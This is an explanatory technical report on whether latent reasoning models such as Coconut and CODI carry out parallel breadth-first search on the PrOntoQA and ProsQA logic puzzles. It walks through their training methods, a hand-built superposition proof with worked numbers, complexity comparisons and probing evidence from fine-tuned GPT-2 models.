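# Do latent reasoning models search in parallel? The evidence from logical reasoning tasks

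## Latent reasoning models, graph search and the two test datasets

A latent reasoning model is a language model that works through the intermediate steps of a problem in vectors of numbers, without turning those steps into words. Most language models that reason write the steps out as text, called a chain of thought (CoT), before giving the answer. Writing takes time because the model produces the text one piece at a time, and each piece commits the model to a single word. In principle, one vector can represent several possible next steps at once, so a latent reasoning model might follow many lines of reasoning in parallel.

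In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced Coconut (from "chain of continuous thought"), the best-known model of this type. They reported that it solves logic puzzles by something close to breadth-first search, which explores all branches of a graph level by level. Zhu, Hao and colleagues then proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) that a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, can search in this way. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them, so only experiments can settle whether trained models search in parallel. Most such experiments use small models and two datasets of artificial logic puzzles.

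### From written steps to hidden vectors

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position using information from earlier positions. The vector at any position after a layer is called a hidden state. A hidden state has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model used in many of the experiments, and 2,048 in Llama-3.2-1B, the other common test model.

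To produce the next word, the model takes the last-layer hidden state at the final position, here h, and multiplies it by a matrix W that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

p(next token) = softmax(W h)

In chain of thought, the model picks one token from this distribution, appends its embedding to the input and runs again on the longer sequence. If the probabilities were 0.55 for one word and 0.45 for another, the next input would be the embedding of the chosen word, which carries no information about the other. Later positions can still use what the lower layers computed at earlier positions, but only the chosen word passes from the top of the network back to the bottom.

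Coconut skips choosing a word and feeds the last hidden state h back in as the next input, in place of the chosen word's embedding. A vector fed back this way is a latent token, which Hao and colleagues call a "continuous thought". A special marker after the question switches the model into latent mode, and another switches it back to text for the answer. To decide when to switch back, Hao and colleagues tried a small classifier and a fixed number of latent tokens, which worked about equally well. They kept the fixed number, which is six for logic puzzles.

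Each latent token requires one more pass through all the layers, just as a written token does, but solving a problem takes far fewer latent tokens. On ProsQA, one of the two puzzle datasets, Hao and colleagues measured 0.15 seconds per problem for Coconut and 0.47 seconds for chain of thought.

The model never needs to convert a latent token into a word, but a researcher can still compute softmax(W h) for it and see which words have the highest probability. This is called vocabulary projection, or the logit lens, and much of what researchers have reported about the contents of latent tokens comes from it.

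### How Coconut and CODI learn

No dataset lists the correct values of latent tokens, so Coconut learns from written solutions, and the training removes their steps one at a time. For example, a puzzle might have the solution "Ann is a fompus. Every fompus is a rompus. Every rompus is a timpus." and the answer "Ann is a timpus." If one latent token replaces each written step, the training sequence changes as follows.

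| Stage | Between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Steps 1, 2 and 3 in words |
| 1 | One latent token, then steps 2 and 3 in words |
| 2 | Two latent tokens, then step 3 in words |
| 3 | Three latent tokens and no words |

Stage k replaces the first k written steps with k × c latent tokens. Hao and colleagues set c to 1 for logic puzzles and 2 for arithmetic. Their puzzles need at most six steps, so training has six stages after the initial one. At stage k, any solution shorter than k steps has no written steps left. GPT-2 trains for five epochs (passes over the data) in each stage, then stays in the last stage until the fiftieth epoch.

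Every stage of training reduces the ordinary language-model loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next word a low probability. This loss is computed only on the text after the latent tokens, not on the question or the latent tokens themselves. Training can still improve the latent tokens because they are differentiable. At stage 1, for example, it propagates the error in predicting "Every fompus is a rompus" back through the latent token and adjusts the weights that produced it.

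Hao and colleagues point out that this objective trains latent tokens to help predict the remaining text, not to compress the steps they replaced. A model may therefore store several candidate steps in one latent token without being explicitly trained to do so. It may equally well store nothing useful there if it can predict the remaining text from the question alone, and the loss would be the same. Hao and colleagues also found that without the stages, GPT-2 did no better than a no-CoT model, which learns only from questions and answers and replies immediately.

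Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, argued that the stages are themselves a weakness, because a model can forget in a later stage what it learned in an earlier one. Their method, CODI, has no stages and relies on self-distillation, in which one network acts as both teacher and student. As teacher, the network reads a question and learns to write the full chain of thought and the answer. As student, it reads the same question, produces six latent tokens and then gives the answer. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

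L = α L(teacher) + β L(student) + γ L(match)

The first two are ordinary word-prediction losses. The matching loss compares teacher and student at the token just before the answer, which is the colon in "The answer is:". It takes the absolute difference between their hidden states at that token and averages it over all layers. No gradient from this term reaches the teacher's side, so it only trains the student to match the teacher. The teacher has processed every written step by the time it reaches the colon, so its hidden state there should contain whatever those steps contributed. The student is not given the written steps, so to match the teacher it has to get the same information from its latent tokens or work it out from the question.

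Two details of CODI matter for later experiments. Shen and colleagues leave the final written step out of the teacher's solution, because otherwise the teacher could copy the result from that step to the answer and its hidden state would hold little of the reasoning. They also pass each latent token through a small two-layer network before feeding it back, which Coconut does not do. They developed and tested CODI on arithmetic word problems, but its results on logic puzzles come from researchers who retrained it.

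Both methods tie latent tokens only loosely to particular steps of the solution, while other methods tie them more closely. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second network that must reconstruct the k-th written step from the k-th latent token alone, and discards that network after training. *Think Silently, Think Fast* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CoLaR, which trains the model to predict, as its next latent token, a compressed sum of the embeddings of several consecutive words of the written solution. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) classes Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised and SIM-CoT and CoLaR as strongly supervised. Close supervision matters for parallel search because it pushes each latent token towards one written step, which describes one branch of the search.

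### Breadth-first search on a small graph

The logic puzzles are graph problems in words. Each concept is a node, and each rule "every X is a Y" is an arrow, or directed edge, from X to Y. The task is graph reachability: given a root node and two candidates, decide which candidate one can reach from the root by following the arrows. Here is a graph with six edges:

r→a, r→b, a→c, b→d, d→e, x→y

The root is r and the candidates are e and y. Breadth-first search starts at the root and at each step follows every edge leaving the nodes it has just reached. The nodes it reaches at a given step are the frontier.

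| Step | Frontier | All nodes reached so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | r | r |
| 1 | a, b | r, a, b |
| 2 | c, d | r, a, b, c, d |
| 3 | e | r, a, b, c, d, e |

The search reaches e at step 3. It never reaches y, because y's only incoming edge starts at x and no path leads from r to x. So the answer is e, which is three edges, or hops, from r.

A search that follows one path at a time may do worse. If it tries a first, it reaches c, finds no way on, returns to r and only then tries b, d and e, crossing five edges one after another. Breadth-first search crosses the same five edges, so here it is faster only if one step can process the whole frontier, which an ordinary computer that handles edges one at a time can't do. Latent tokens are attractive because they could make this possible. If the first encoded both a and b, the second c and d, and the third e, they would solve the puzzle in three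 steps without backtracking. A written chain of thought has to name either a or b in its first step, before the text has shown that a leads to a dead end.

### PrOntoQA and ProsQA

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built PrOntoQA to test whether language models can reason or merely recall. Its concepts have invented names such as "wumpus", so a model cannot have learned the facts from ordinary text. A program generates a small hierarchy of concepts, some with properties, and writes it out as short sentences. It then states that an individual belongs to one of the concepts and asks a true-or-false question about that individual. A miniature example is: "Every dumpus is a sterpus. Every sterpus is bitter. Sam is a dumpus. True or false: Sam is not bitter." The answer is "false". Saparov and He also added distractor sentences to remove cues that would let a model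 guess the answer without reasoning.

Their results help explain why later researchers became interested in search. They gave InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, eight worked examples and asked it to write out its steps. On five-hop problems with invented names, 93.2% of its steps followed strictly from the premises. When a solution failed, the first mistake was most often at a fork, where the model took a valid step that did not lead to the goal. A model that kept both branches open would not have to choose between them.

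The version of PrOntoQA in the work on latent reasoning requires six steps. It is still a mild test of search. In the example that Hao and colleagues give, a wrong turn leads to one further concept and stops there, so a model could avoid most mistakes by looking a single step ahead. They created ProsQA to make wrong turns more costly. A ProsQA question names an individual and asks which of two concepts it belongs to. The small graph above becomes a ProsQA puzzle if r is Ann, x is Bob and the other nodes are invented concepts:

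> Every fompus is a rompus. Ann is a lorpus. Bob is a yumpus. Every rompus is a timpus. Ann is a fompus. Every lorpus is a jelpus. Is Ann a timpus or a yumpus?

Real ProsQA problems are several times larger. Their graphs average 23 nodes and 36 edges. The shortest path from the individual to the correct concept is three to six hops long, with an average of 3.8. On average, 1.6 paths tie for shortest.

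The distracting paths come from the way Hao and colleagues generate these graphs. The program starts with two unconnected roots and adds nodes one at a time, linking each to a few randomly chosen existing nodes. It favours nodes deep in the graph, which makes both correct and incorrect paths longer. For 35% of new nodes, it rules out any link that would make them descendants of the second root, and for another 35% it does the same for the first root. This produces two families of similar size. The correct answer is a node at the end of a path from the first root. The wrong answer is at the end of a path from the second root and cannot be reached from the first. Since a chain of rules leads to each candidate, a model cannot identify the wrong one by checking whether any chain leads to it. The program also shuffles the order of the two candidates in the question.

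| | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Question | True or false | Which of two concepts |
| Reasoning steps | 6 | 3 to 6 |
| Training problems | 9,000 | 17,886 |
| Validation problems | 200 | 300 |
| Test problems | 800 | 500 |

Random guessing scores about 50% on either dataset, which is the baseline for every accuracy figure. The step counts in the table come from *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026), which tests Coconut and CODI on both datasets. Studies that train small models from random weights often use a modified ProsQA. The version in *Reasoning by Superposition* has 14,785 training problems and an average solution of 3.5 steps, so results on it do not transfer directly to the original dataset.

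The latent models receive six latent tokens on every problem, including those with a three-hop solution, so the set-up does not require the second latent token to correspond to the second hop.

### Four claims inside one

The statement that a model searches in parallel combines four claims, and each needs its own test.

1. A latent state holds several live candidates at once. In the example, the first latent token encodes both a and b.
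2. The set of candidates advances along the graph from one latent token to the next, from a and b to c and d, and then to e.
3. The answer depends on this set, so that deleting or corrupting it changes how often the model answers e.
4. The procedure still works on paths longer than any in the training data.

To test whether candidates move deeper into the graph, a researcher can record the probability of every node at every latent token and compare it with the node's depth. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) does this on ProsQA and finds that deeper nodes tend to gain probability at later latent tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.833. A breadth-first search would produce this order, but so would a model following a single path, such as b then d then e. The correlation therefore supports parallel search only together with evidence that the model keeps several branches as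 candidates at the same time.

Testing whether a model depends on its latent tokens requires intervening on them, because a hidden state can contain information that the rest of the network ignores. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) stresses this difference between what a researcher can read from a model and what the model uses. The usual tests remove the latent tokens, add noise to them or swap in others, and then check the answer. If accuracy stays the same, the model did not need a search in its latent tokens, even if their contents look like one.

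Testing a model on paths longer than those in training helps show whether it learned a general procedure or habits that fit the training problems. If the small graph continued from e to f and then to g, a model that expands its frontier at each step would need only two more latent tokens. Success would be strong evidence for search, but failure would be weaker evidence against it, since a model might search properly within six latent tokens and fail at a seventh because it never saw one in training.

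The claim about several live candidates is the easiest of the four to support and the weakest on its own. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) say that a model reasons in superposition when a hidden state encodes a distribution over several possible continuations. Taken literally, this definition covers any uncertain prediction. An ordinary language model that has read the puzzle about Ann and has to continue "Ann is a" will divide its probability between "lorpus" and "fompus", because the text contains both sentences. It can do this by looking up the two facts, without any search. A chain-of-thought model does the same just before it picks its first word.

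Coconut's training makes such a spread even more likely. Dilgren and Wiegreffe observe that the model spends most of its training stages learning to continue in words after a few latent tokens, so plausible next steps should share the probability when it is prompted to do so. Aswal and colleagues add that superposition requires wrong candidates to keep competing with the right one, and a rising probability for the right node does not show this. They also found search-like patterns in a GPT-2 control that never fed its hidden states back as input.

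Even if c and d appeared together in the second latent token, that would not prove the model was searching, because it could have computed both while processing the question. In a search, c and d would appear there because a and b were in the first latent token. Altering the first latent token and checking whether the second changes would test this.

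## The proof that a transformer can search many paths at once

*Reasoning by Superposition* describes a two-layer transformer in which c and d enter the second latent token because a and b are in the first. Its designers worked out the weights by hand instead of training them. They proved that one fixed set of weights solves graph reachability on every directed graph up to a chosen size, as long as the model produces as many latent tokens as the graph's diameter. The diameter is the largest number of hops on a shortest path between any two connected nodes, which in the example graph is three, from r to e. A proof that suitable weights exist is called an expressivity result.

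### How two layers add one hop

The model receives the graph as a list of edges, not as English sentences. Each edge takes up three positions: the source node, the target node and a marker that closes the edge. The prompt starts with an opening token, followed by the edges, a question marker, the two candidates, a reasoning marker and the root, whose embedding serves as latent token zero. The prompt for the example graph fills 24 positions. The latent tokens take positions 25, 26 and 27, and an answer marker takes position 28.

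Every vector has four compartments. One holds the content, which for an ordinary token is its embedding. Two are buffers that start out empty, and the last encodes the vector's position in the sequence.

Information moves between positions through attention heads. For the position that is reading, a head computes a query vector, and for each position it could read from, a key vector. The inner product of query and key gives a score, softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the head adds up what it reads in those proportions. The basic component of the proof is a head called an attention chooser. From one particular kind of token it looks back a fixed number of positions, written ℓ. From any other token it looks at the opening token, where it reads nothing. Its score for reading position j from position i is

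score(i, j) = η [ ⟨p(i), p(j + ℓ)⟩ + ξ m(i) ⟨p(1), p(j)⟩ ]

Here p is the position code, made of sines and cosines, and η and ξ are large constants. The number m(i) is zero if the token at i is of the chosen kind and at least one otherwise. When m(i) is zero, only the first term remains, and it peaks at j = i − ℓ because a position code matches itself better than it matches any other. When m(i) is one or more, the second term dominates and peaks at j = 1. In both cases, a large η puts nearly all the attention weight on the position with the highest score. The proof also covers rotary position embedding, another common way of encoding positions.

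The first layer has five choosers. Two act at the edge markers: one copies the source from two positions back into the first buffer, and the other copies the target from one position back into the second. The marker that closes b→d then holds both b and d. Two more choosers copy both candidates into the second buffer of the reasoning marker. The fifth copies the last latent token into the first buffer of the answer marker.

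The second layer has a single head, which selects edges. It uses the content of the current latent token as the query and the source stored at each edge marker as the key. The token embeddings are orthonormal (each has length one and is perpendicular to the others), so the inner product of query and key is positive if the source is among the nodes in the latent token and zero if it is not. With a large enough scaling constant, the head divides its attention evenly among the matching edges and gives almost none to the rest. It then adds the targets of the matching edges to the latent token. If k edges match, each adds 1/(k√3) to the component along its target. The √3 comes from normalising the edge marker's vector, which contains three embeddings (its own, the source and the target).

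This sum contains the right nodes in unequal amounts, along with traces of wrong ones, because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. The layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately, cleans it up. It measures the component along every token's embedding, replaces each component of at least 1/(4n) by one and every smaller component by zero, where n is the number of nodes, and adds the surviving embeddings together again. Normalisation then scales the result to length one. The c-th latent token is therefore

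t(c) = (1/√|V(c)|) × the sum of u(v) over all nodes v in V(c)

where V(c) is the set of nodes that the root can reach within c hops, |V(c)| is their number and u(v) is the embedding of node v.

### The example graph in numbers

The example graph has eight nodes, so the cut-off is 1/32, or about 0.031. Its six edges are r→a, r→b, a→c, b→d, d→e and x→y.

| Latent token | Matching edges | Components before the clean-up | Components after it |
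|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r→a, r→b | r 1; a and b 0.289 | r, a, b: 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 |
| 2 | The same, with a→c and b→d | r 0.577; a and b 0.722; c and d 0.144 | r, a, b, c, d: 1/√5 ≈ 0.447 |
| 3 | The same, with d→e | r 0.447; a, b, c and d 0.563; e 0.115 | r, a, b, c, d, e: 1/√6 ≈ 0.408 |

After two latent tokens, the vector has no component along e. After three, it is the normalised sum of six node vectors, which gives e a signal of 1/√6. The signal for y stays zero however long the model continues, because the edge x→y never matches.

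At the answer marker, the second-layer head attends to the reasoning marker and reads the two candidates there. The MLP adds one unit for each candidate and one for each node in the last latent token. The answer e then has two units, while y, the other five reached nodes and the answer marker have one each. After division by the vector's length, √11, the scores are 0.603 for e and 0.302 for y, so the model outputs e. If the model stopped after two latent tokens, e and y would tie with one unit each. Extra latent tokens do no harm because the set of reached nodes has stopped growing by then, so a model that always produces six still outputs e.

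Unlike textbook breadth-first search, which expands only the frontier at each step, the construction keeps every node reached so far in its latent token and gives the root as much weight as the newest node. Each step also selects the old edges again. A trained model could search in parallel while weighting the nodes differently, and the small trained models described later in the report do favour the frontier.

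### What the theorem assumes

A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular vectors, so orthonormal embeddings require the model's width to grow in proportion to its vocabulary. GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, cannot meet this condition. Many more vectors fit if they only have to be nearly perpendicular, and *Reasoning by Superposition* suggests that a real model could pack the content and the buffers together this way, though the theorem covers only exactly perpendicular vectors.

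The proof also assumes one token per node and a ready-made marker for every edge. A fine-tuned GPT-2 instead receives sentences like "Every fompus is a rompus", and its tokenizer usually splits such invented names into several tokens. The model must therefore assemble each node and edge from the text before it can do anything like the second-layer step.

The threshold in the MLP is another idealisation. A step function has zero gradient everywhere except at the jump, so ordinary training could not adjust this exact network. A learned version would need a smooth function that approximates the step. The construction also assumes a maximum input length fixed in advance, though within that limit the same weights work for every graph.

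### How many written steps the same search takes

For comparison, *Reasoning by Superposition* cites a construction by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal in which a transformer of fixed depth solves reachability on a graph of n nodes with O(n²) written steps (at most a constant times n²). *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) gives a procedure with the same bound for an abstract model that can attend to only a little of its input at each step. In this procedure, the chain visits one node at a time and writes one entry for every node in the graph, recording whether an edge leads there. With up to n visits and n entries per visit, the total is at most about n².

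This is the best construction that the designers of the superposition network knew of, but they didn't prove that it is the shortest possible. They leave a lower bound for written chains to future work, and without one they can't establish a strict separation between the two kinds of reasoning. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Bavandpour, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove such a bound for a restricted type of transformer, in which each head reads exactly one position. On graphs without cycles, its written chain must be at least a constant times |E| log|V| long, where |E| is the number of edges and |V| the number of nodes, and a written breadth-first search achieves this length. In graphs with few edges per node, such as those in ProsQA with 36 edges for 23 nodes, |E| log|V| grows far more slowly than n². So the quadratic figure overstates how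 long a written search has to be, at least in that setting.

Their bound also doesn't complete the comparison, because it applies only to hard attention, while the superposition network depends on a head that spreads its attention over several edges at once. Ordinary transformers can spread their attention when they reason in words too, and none of these works shows how few written steps they would need.

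A written chain that simply names b, d and e has three steps, the same as the number of latent tokens. A written chain needs more steps only to try out branches. A model that could find the right path while reading the question would not need those extra steps, so latent tokens save steps only for a model that has to search after it has read the question.

### Whether training leads to superposition

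In a companion paper, *Emergence of Superposition*, the same team (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed how gradient descent changes the second-layer head that selects edges. They reduced that head to one number, μ, which they call the index-matching logit. It measures how strongly a node in the latent token attends to its own outgoing edges. The model does not use the graph's structure when μ = 0, but at any positive μ the next latent token contains every node reachable within one more hop.

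Suppose the current latent token holds K nodes with equal weight. The score of a node v as the next step is then

score(v) = (1/√K) × (r(v) + μ d(v))

where r(v) is one if the latent token already contains v and zero otherwise, and d(v) is the number of edges that lead to v from nodes in the latent token. Coconut's training rewards a high score for the one node that comes next in the written solution. Under this loss, Zhu and colleagues showed, μ changes at a rate proportional to

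d* − F(μ)

d* is the value of d for that next node, and F(μ) is the average of d over all nodes, weighted by the model's current probability for each. F rises with μ because a larger μ shifts probability to nodes with many incoming edges. If d* is below the highest value of d in the graph, the two terms balance at some finite μ and training stops there. If d* equals the highest value, μ grows without limit.

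Adding an edge b→c to the example graph shows why a finite limit favours superposition. After one latent token, the model holds r, a and b. Two edges now lead from these nodes to c, and one leads to d. The written solution passes through d, so d* is 1. At μ = 0 the average F is about 0.63, so μ grows. It settles at μ ≈ 1.36, where F = 1, c has a probability of 0.24 and d has 0.11. The model favours c, which is a dead end, but still keeps both branches. At μ = 10, c would have over 300 times the probability of d. The model would in effect have discarded the correct branch because fewer edges lead to d, a local feature that doesn't indicate which branch reaches the destination.

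Without the extra edge, c and d each have one incoming edge and d* equals the highest value, so μ grows without limit. This does no harm here because both branches gain equally. The limit on μ protects a branch only when the branches have different numbers of incoming edges.

Zhu and colleagues also considered a loss that accepts any reachable node as correct. They proved that this loss makes μ grow without limit, because it doesn't penalise the model for putting all its probability on c. Training on a single path per problem can therefore preserve alternatives better than training that accepts all of them as correct.

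For the final answer, they also analysed how strongly the answer marker carries over the nodes in the last latent token and how strongly it raises the two candidates. Only the correct candidate benefits from both. They proved that training increases the two strengths in a fixed ratio until the correct candidate's probability approaches one. The result also holds for new graphs, provided that no other node outweighs the correct candidate in the latent token by more than any did in the training set.

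The proof uses a heavily simplified model. The first layer already copies sources and targets to the edge markers when the analysis begins. The second layer has no MLP and uses linear attention without the softmax. The loss averages over all relabellings of the nodes, so a single number can describe the head. Most important for the question of search, the analysis of each stage assumes that earlier stages have produced a latent token with equal weights on all reached nodes. In the scores above, one trained step yields unequal weights, so the result of one stage does not quite match the starting point of the next. The proof explains why a model that has begun to search in superposition would continue, but it gives weaker grounds for expecting a twelve-layer model fine-tuned on English sentences to start searching this way.

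### Training with parallel traces as targets

Researchers can also train a model explicitly to search in parallel. *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2025) presents CoT2, in which each latent token is a mixture of word embeddings weighted by the model's probabilities for the next word, whereas Coconut passes on the raw hidden state.

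The main task Gozeten and colleagues study is to put a plus or minus sign before each number in a list so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. It is closely related to the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. For the numbers 2, 1 and 4, the possible totals after one number are 2 and −2. After two they are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and after three there are eight, of which 1 is the answer (−2 − 1 + 4). They proved that a transformer with one layer can solve the task by keeping all 2^k partial totals in its k-th latent token. Searching in parallel reduces the number of steps, but each total is stored as a sine and cosine pair in its own slot, so the required width of the vector doubles with every number in the list.

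They also give a more general limit on capacity. A vector that stores B out of v possible states needs at least some constant times B log(v/B) dimensions for the states to be reliably recoverable in the worst case. Gozeten and colleagues showed the effect of this limit in small experiments. They trained two-layer GPT-2-style models from scratch on lists of four digits, which have 16 possible sign patterns, and varied how many of the corresponding traces the training targets combined.

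| Traces in the target | 16 dimensions | 24 dimensions | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary chain of thought) | 55.5% | 70.4% | 84.9% |
| 4 | 64.2% | 88.3% | 99.0% |
| 8 | 67.4% | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| 16 (all) | 55.3% | 96.6% | 98.9% |

In the narrowest model, following all 16 traces was no more accurate than following one, but in wider models, following four or more was far more accurate.

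A second set of theorems compares CoT2 with sampling many written chains. If the model's response to a mixture of tokens is exactly the mixture of its responses to each token alone, one latent chain computes the answer distribution that sampled written chains would approach as their number grows. A variant that averages K sampled tokens at each step needs about 1/K as many runs as written chains for the same precision. This linearity condition is strong, because attention and MLPs are generally nonlinear. It also means that the branches don't affect one another, so processing them in parallel can only produce the same answer distribution in fewer runs.

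CoT2 differs from Coconut mainly in its training targets. At each step, Gozeten and colleagues give the model a target that specifies which states the parallel traces occupy. On ProsQA, the target at step t covers all nodes that can be reached from the root in t hops. They trained four-layer, 32-dimensional models from scratch on a version of the dataset with five-hop questions and graphs given as node embeddings instead of text. CoT2 scored 93.4%, Coconut 90.0%, chain of thought 68.5% and no-CoT 54.9%. If the CoT2 model represents several branches, it does so because its targets specify them. Coconut came close without such targets, but we cannot tell from its accuracy alone whether it used the same method.

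Optimising for correct answers can also reduce parallelism by making a model commit to a path earlier. Gozeten and colleagues took a one-layer, 24-dimensional model trained on single written traces of the sign task and applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. With three sampled tokens per latent step, accuracy rose from 39.8% to 52.6%, while the entropy of the first latent token, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, fell from 0.37 to 0.06.

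### When latent steps are provably more powerful

The constructions so far each concern a single task. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compare the two kinds of reasoning over classes of problems. They describe a computation as a graph in which each node applies a simple function to the results of earlier nodes. Computing (1 + 2) × (3 + 4), for instance, takes two additions and a multiplication. The graph's size is its number of nodes, and its depth is the number of operations in the longest chain where each operation uses the result of the previous one, here two.

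They proved that written steps can evaluate such a graph one node at a time, in a number of steps proportional to the graph's size. Latent steps can evaluate all nodes at the same depth together, so the number of steps is proportional to the graph's depth. The latent result applies to both Coconut and looped transformers, which pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. The saving in steps again comes with greater width, as the bound on the latent model's parameters is larger by a factor equal to the graph's size.

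These results show only what is sufficient. To prove a true separation, Xu and Sato used classes of Boolean circuits to show that written chains cannot do as well. The class TC^k contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits of depth about (log n)^k can solve, where n is the input length and the gates can compare a count of inputs with a threshold. Latent models with about (log n)^k steps solve exactly the problems in TC^k. Written chains with the same number of steps solve only problems in TC^(k−1), because a circuit of constant depth can reproduce log n written steps at once. Latent models are therefore strictly more powerful for the same number of steps if TC^(k−1) and TC^k are different classes, which most complexity theorists expect but no one has proved. The theorem also allows a different model for each input length and a width that grows polynomially with that length, whereas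 a trained model has one set of weights and a fixed width.

Latent chains do not have this advantage on every problem. They are deterministic, while the model chooses at random whenever it samples a word in a written chain. Xu and Sato proved, under another standard but unproven assumption, that written chains can approximate certain counts that latent chains cannot, even with polynomially many steps. A typical example is the number of solutions to a set of constraints, because random sampling is a good way to estimate it.

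Their results imply that a wide enough latent model can solve reachability in a number of steps proportional to log n, because reachability belongs to TC^1. Breadth-first search, which advances one hop at a time, needs 999 steps to cross a chain of 1,000 nodes. A quicker method finds all pairs of nodes at most two hops apart, combines these into pairs at most four hops apart, then eight, and covers the chain in ten rounds. Latent tokens could in principle carry out either method, but only breadth-first search would produce a frontier that advances from one latent token to the next.

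### From possible weights to learned ones

An expressivity proof therefore doesn't establish which of several procedures a model uses, even if the model solves the task perfectly. Which one it learns depends on how easily gradient descent reaches each procedure and how well each fits the training data, and the proof covers neither. Xu and Sato's theorems show that Coconut and looped transformers have the same expressive power at these step counts, but in their experiments they found looped transformers easier to train and used only those to represent latent reasoning.

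The choice of training method matters on ordinary arithmetic problems too. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) compared several methods on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using school mathematics problems whose written solutions consist of short equations (the GSM8k-Aug dataset). Chain of thought reached 61.9% accuracy, CODI 53.0% and Coconut 45.3% (the Coconut figure comes from the CODI paper). When the written solutions were long and realistic, averaging about 350 tokens, the best latent method was only about 40% as accurate as chain of thought. These problems do not test graph search, but they show how far a trained latent model can fall short of written chain of thought, even though the theory would allow it to do as well or better.

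Coconut's loss on logic puzzles does not favour any one procedure. The hand-built network needs several latent tokens to search because its two layers can add only one hop at a time. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, which could follow several edges while the model is still reading the question. *Reasoning by Superposition* cites a proof that transformers can solve reachability with no intermediate steps if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input size. A model of ordinary depth may therefore have little need to learn the search that the theorem describes on graphs as small as those in ProsQA.

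## Signs of search read from the latent states of fine-tuned models

The claim that trained models search in parallel dates to December 2024, when Hao and colleagues described a GPT-2 small that they had fine-tuned on ProsQA with their method, Coconut. Coconut was far more accurate than chain of thought on this task, and the words the model produced after a few latent tokens looked like the frontier of a breadth-first search. In 2026, three groups trained models with the same method, re-examined the latent tokens, and found other explanations for both observations.

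### The accuracy gap

On the ProsQA test set, Coconut answered 97.0% of problems correctly, compared with 77.5% for chain of thought and 76.7% for no-CoT. Writing out the steps thus improved GPT-2's accuracy by only 0.8 points over answering directly. On PrOntoQA, where wrong branches end quickly, the three scores were much closer (99.8%, 98.8% and 93.8%, respectively). Hao and colleagues attribute the difference on ProsQA to planning, arguing that written steps commit a model to one branch too early.

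They also trained several variants of GPT-2 that help locate the source of the gain. Some replace the latent tokens with pause tokens, which are extra input positions with a learned embedding and no reasoning content of their own. One uses iCoT, an earlier method that gradually deletes the written solution until only the answer remains.

| Model | Training removes written steps in stages | Between question and answer | ProsQA accuracy |
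|---|---|---|---|
| iCoT | Yes | Nothing | 98.2% |
| Coconut | Yes | Latent tokens | 97.0% |
| Coconut with pause tokens | Yes | Pause tokens | 96.6% |
| Coconut without latent tokens | Yes | Nothing | 95.5% |
| Chain of thought | No | Written steps | 77.5% |
| No-CoT | No | Nothing | 76.7% |
| Coconut without stages | No | Latent tokens | 76.1% |
| Pause tokens without stages | No | Pause tokens | 75.9% |

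Every model trained by gradually removing its written steps scored above 95%, and every other model scored below 78%. Latent tokens made little difference within either group. Coconut and its pause-token variant differ by less than the 0.8-point margin of error on the variant's score. Hao and colleagues noted how well the gradually trained variants did and suggested that computing capacity may not be the limiting factor on the two logic datasets. The accuracy gap between the groups is therefore weak evidence for search in latent tokens, and the case for search depends on what those tokens contain.

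### Making the model continue in words

Coconut can switch from latent tokens to words at any point, because its training stages included solutions that were part latent and part written. To examine the latent reasoning, Hao and colleagues placed the marker that ends latent mode after k latent tokens, so that the model would write the rest of the solution from step k + 1. They tried every k from 0 to 6 with the same weights.

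They scored the written steps as well as the answer. A path was correct if it was one of the shortest routes to the right concept. Other paths were valid but longer than necessary, led to the wrong concept, or contained an edge that was not in the question, which they call a hallucination. When the first steps were latent, they counted the remaining written steps as correct if some valid beginning could complete the path. If the model wrote only an answer, they recorded whether it was right.

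Final accuracy rose with k, the number of latent tokens. The share of correct paths and answers also rose, while invented edges and wrong destinations became rarer. But the scoring of paths favours a high k. With three latent tokens on a four-step problem, the model writes only one step, so it has few chances to make a mistake, and that step might be valid after several different beginnings. This bias doesn't affect final accuracy, but the rise in final accuracy shows only that the model did better when it wrote less.

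To see which branches the model was evaluating, Hao and colleagues measured the probability that each concept would be the first the model wrote after the latent tokens. The tokenizer splits most of the invented names, so they multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in each name. In ProsQA, the first written step has the form "Alex is a lempus" and later steps begin with "Every". The next concept should therefore be a child of Alex in the graph after one latent token, and a grandchild after two. They interpret this probability as an implicit value function, meaning the model's estimate of how likely a node is to lead to the answer.

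In one example problem, Alex has four children: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After one latent token, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to lempus. After two, it gave the highest, 0.87, to rorpus, a child of grimpus. A greedy search would have continued from lempus, but the model moved to a different branch. With one latent token, it wrote a path to an irrelevant concept, and with two it solved the problem. The chain-of-thought model reached a dead end and produced a rule that was not in the problem, "Every yumpus is a rempus".

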